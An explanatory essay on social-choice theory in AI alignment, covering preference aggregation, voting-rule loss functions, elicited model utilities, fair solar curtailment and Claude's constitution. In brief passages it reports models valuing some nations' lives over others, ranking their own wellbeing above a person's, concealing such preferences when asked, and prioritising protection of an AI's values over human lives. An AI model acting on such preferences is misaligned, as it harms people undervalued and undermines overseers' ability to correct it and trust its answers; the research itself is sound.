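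The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. The top-ranked language model could serve users much worse on average than a lower-ranked one.

The Nash-based method's better worst case does not protect the users who hate the joke. On a 0-to-1 scale with β at 10, the joke gives an average utility of 0.07 and leaving it out gives 0.30. The method still chooses the joke, which is a distortion of 4.3 and within its limit of 5. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when there are two options, both methods always choose the one the majority prefers, however small that majority is.

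These averages also assume that a utility of 1 is the same amount for everyone. This is weaker than range normalisation, because nobody's utilities have to reach 0 or 1, so some users can have less at stake than others. But the comparisons cannot confirm it, because Bo could feel everything twice as strongly as Ann and still choose no more consistently than she does. The distortion results show how badly a method can do given a common scale, but not where that scale would come from.

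### Making the rule explicit

In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) argue that developers choose an aggregation rule whenever they choose a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design loss functions for two other voting rules. Copeland's rule scores each option by how many others it beats by a majority, whatever the margin. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking that conflicts with the fewest comparisons. If one option beats every other by a majority, both rules choose it, but the Borda count sometimes does not. Neither rule helps the minority here, because 51 per cent is enough for a majority.

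Aouad and colleagues propose a method that also follows the majority in each comparison. They prove that this gives the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are symmetric, so that someone who likes an answer much more than average is matched by someone who likes it much less. In simulations with artificial users modelled on real people, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. But symmetry fails in the joke case, where one group is 3.3 above the average of −2.3 and the other is 7.7 below it, so this method also selects the joke.

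Kim and colleagues would instead use the comparisons to estimate how many people rank each option first, then give each option a share of the answers that reflects that estimate. If the shares were fully proportional, about 51 per cent of answers would include the joke. Nearly half would leave it out, as the minority prefers, but that share would stay the same if the minority hated the joke even more.

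To take account of how strong people's preferences are, developers need to know which choices came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons cannot identify the average utility, but that as few as two comparisons per person allow an approximate correction. They also prove that only rules that add up people's utilities give a definite answer here. Choices reveal only the gaps between a person's utilities, so adding a constant to all of that person's utilities must not change the combined ranking. This excludes the Nash product and any rule that protects the worst off. D'Aspremont and Gevers derived the utilitarian sum from the same requirement, but they took the common unit of utility as given. Shirali and colleagues derive it from the assumption that equally consistent choices show equally strong preferences.

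Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, go further and let a planner limit the harm to any person or group. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of the outcome. A system's average effect on those features across all its decisions is then enough to calculate how much better or worse off each person is than under a system that chooses at random.

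If a system repeatedly chooses between A and B at random, Ann, Bo and Cy get 7, 5 and 5.5 units on average. Always choosing A gives the highest total, but Cy then gets 1.5 units less than under random choice. If such a limit bars anyone from losing more than 1 unit relative to random choice, the system gets the highest total by choosing A five times in six. Ann then gains 2 units, Bo loses 0.67 and Cy loses 1. The limit protects people equally only if their units are comparable. Wojtowicz and colleagues use Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up people's welfare, but the theorem leaves open how much each person's units should count.

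A rule that responds to reported intensity also gives people a reason to exaggerate. A user who slightly dislikes jokes could report −100 and outweigh the 70 who like them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody can gain by lying if and only if each participant in effect gets her favourite item from a menu that depends only on what the others report. One rule that meets this condition picks a participant at random and follows her preferences. It would leave out the joke 30 per cent of the time, however strongly the minority felt. Developers who want honest reports may have to give up some of the information needed to calculate the sum.

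### Exchange rates inferred from models' choices

Researchers have also tried to work out how language models themselves trade one person's interests against another's. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, and fitted a utility to each outcome. For N lives saved in a given country, they fitted the curve

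U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

with separate values of a and b for each country. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which the curves give equal utility. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives counted as much as one Japanese life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

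The logarithm makes these rates sensitive to small differences. If a is 1 for both countries, a rate of ten to one corresponds to a gap of 2.3 between their values of b. Halving the gap would reduce the rate to about 3.2 to one.

The rates also change with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put similar questions to five models, with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They collected over 1.2 million choices, about half of them in a separate study of attitudes to countries. For the rest, they set the utility of "no change" to 0 and calculated the ratio of each outcome's utility to that of every other. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models. This figure ranged from 1.69 for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B,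 to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The monetary value of a human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

In contrast, the overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. Every model can distinguish a nuclear war from a small debt, but the order within a category was less stable, especially for human lives and animals. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for no region when given no context.

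Some of the factor of 2.47 may be noise, because the largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing real has changed. Trhlik and colleagues checked for this in their study of countries. For one model, changing the context produced significant differences in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for rewording the question and 5 per cent for changing how randomly the model picks its words. Noise therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the effect on exchange rates.

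The broad ranking is stable enough to treat as something like a set of values, but the exchange rates are not. A rate of ten to one describes how GPT-4o answered one kind of question, and we should expect a different figure when it drafts a news story or advises a hospital. The rates still matter because a system that undervalues some people's lives in only one task can do harm in that task. Developers need to measure them in the tasks people will use the system for.

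Even a perfectly stable rate could mean either that the model's estimate of the welfare in an American life is lower or that the model gives the same welfare less weight. The weights of Harsanyi's planner are ambiguous in the same way. Trhlik and colleagues add that a change of context might alter a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user expects to read.

The rule for combining people's interests can also change with the question. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to divide goods fairly. In one example, three goods are worth 45, 20 and 35 to one person and 35, 40 and 25 to another.

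| Aim | First person gets | Second person gets | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | First and third goods | Second good | 80 and 40 |
| Best for the worse off | First good | Second and third goods | 45 and 65 |
| Equality | Third good | First good | 35 and 35 |

In similar problems, people often chose the most equal division, while the models rarely produced it unless it had another advantage, such as leaving nobody envious. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently preferred equality when they had to select the fairest division from a list. Those models are now old, but the result shows that a model's written answer about fairness may not predict how it would divide resources.

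### Controllers that state what they can compare

Engineers who automate electricity grids, roads and water supplies face a narrower version of the problem. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these engineers use the theorems of the 1970s to choose a rule. The engineer first describes what each person loses under each decision. She then decides which losses she can compare between people, which narrows the choice of rule. Next, she sets whatever the rule leaves open, such as weights or a baseline. Finally, she runs the rule and publishes her assumptions with the result.

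Suppose two households have solar panels that could produce 6 and 3 kilowatts, but the local grid can accept only 6 in total. The operator has to cut 3 kilowatts.

| What the operator assumes | Rule | Large household | Small household |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can tell who loses more | Make the largest loss as small as possible | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Households' losses are not comparable, and the baseline is no output | Nash product | 3 | 3 |
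| Losses are not comparable, but each household has a baseline and a best case | Equal fractions of the best case | 4 | 2 |
| A kilowatt is worth more to the large household | Utilitarian sum | 6 | 0 |
| A kilowatt is worth more to the small household | Utilitarian sum | 3 | 3 |

The first row also assumes that a lost kilowatt hurts both households equally. If the operator assumes this and uses the sum, every division that fills the grid is equally good. When she can compare both levels and units, Hall and colleagues allow her to use the average loss plus a term for inequality.

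*A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* recommends Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule of equal fractions for household solar power. The Nash product can reduce a household's output after a grid expansion meant to benefit that household, which would discourage people from investing in panels. Equal fractions avoid this. The paper also shows that several existing schemes use this rule with different reference points. Some start from zero output, and others start from the power each household uses itself, so they share out only what is left to export.

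Hall and colleagues' procedure is clearly better than choosing a fairness index for its familiarity. Engineers often use the Gini index, which measures inequality. A controller that minimised it would level down, choosing losses of 3 and 3 over losses of 1 and 2 even though both people would be worse off.

But the procedure leaves the engineer much freedom. Two operators with the same meters and households could give the large household different amounts, 4.5 or 3 kilowatts, by claiming to know different things about losses. As Nebel argued, ignorance about welfare does not by itself commit anyone to a particular rule. An operator who cannot compare losses also needs a reason to treat zero output as the baseline. Publishing the assumption at least gives the households something specific to challenge.

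Unlike a planner who decides once, a controller makes the same kind of decision many times and can measure the results, so it can compensate a household tomorrow for a cut today. The engineer must then choose whether the rule applies to expected losses or to the losses people actually suffer, which is the question that divided ex ante from ex post prioritarians.

### Judgement and collective input

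A general-purpose assistant handles too many kinds of request for an engineer to list everyone's losses in advance. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's published description of how its Claude models should behave, compares clear rules with good judgement and generally favours judgement. Rules are more predictable and transparent, and they make a model harder to manipulate, but they can lead to bad results in situations that nobody foresaw. Judgement can weigh competing considerations in new cases, but it is less predictable and harder for people to evaluate.

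Claude's 84-page constitution appeared on 21 January 2026, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. The constitution explains the reasons for its values and discusses how Claude should balance conflicting interests. Its first requirement is that Claude be "broadly safe", which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. It distinguishes between the parties whose instructions Claude should consider: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. It also offers heuristics for weighing helpfulness to these parties against other values.

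This is a reasonable approach to requests that have little in common, but it makes the exchange rates hard to inspect. Whenever a model helps a user in a way that disadvantages another person, its choice implies an exchange rate between their interests, and nobody can look that rate up. Results from Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rate may vary from one task to the next. A grid operator can publish her rule because she divides one measurable resource among known households, but someone writing a constitution has no list of the people affected or of what they might lose.

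The public could also decide what weights a model should use. Mazeika and colleagues propose training a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group selected by lot to represent the population. They tested the idea with simulated citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data. Training on the assembly's preferences reduced the model's political bias, including in situations outside the training data.

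Simulated citizens are easy to consult, but they cannot object to how a model has represented them. Language models also tend to understate how much people's wellbeing differs, so a simulated assembly could miss the minority with most at stake. Real citizens would avoid that problem and could discuss the question before answering, but someone would still have to combine their answers. If developers pooled the citizens' pairwise choices anonymously and fitted a single reward to them, they would in effect be using the Borda count again, which would still rank the joke first.
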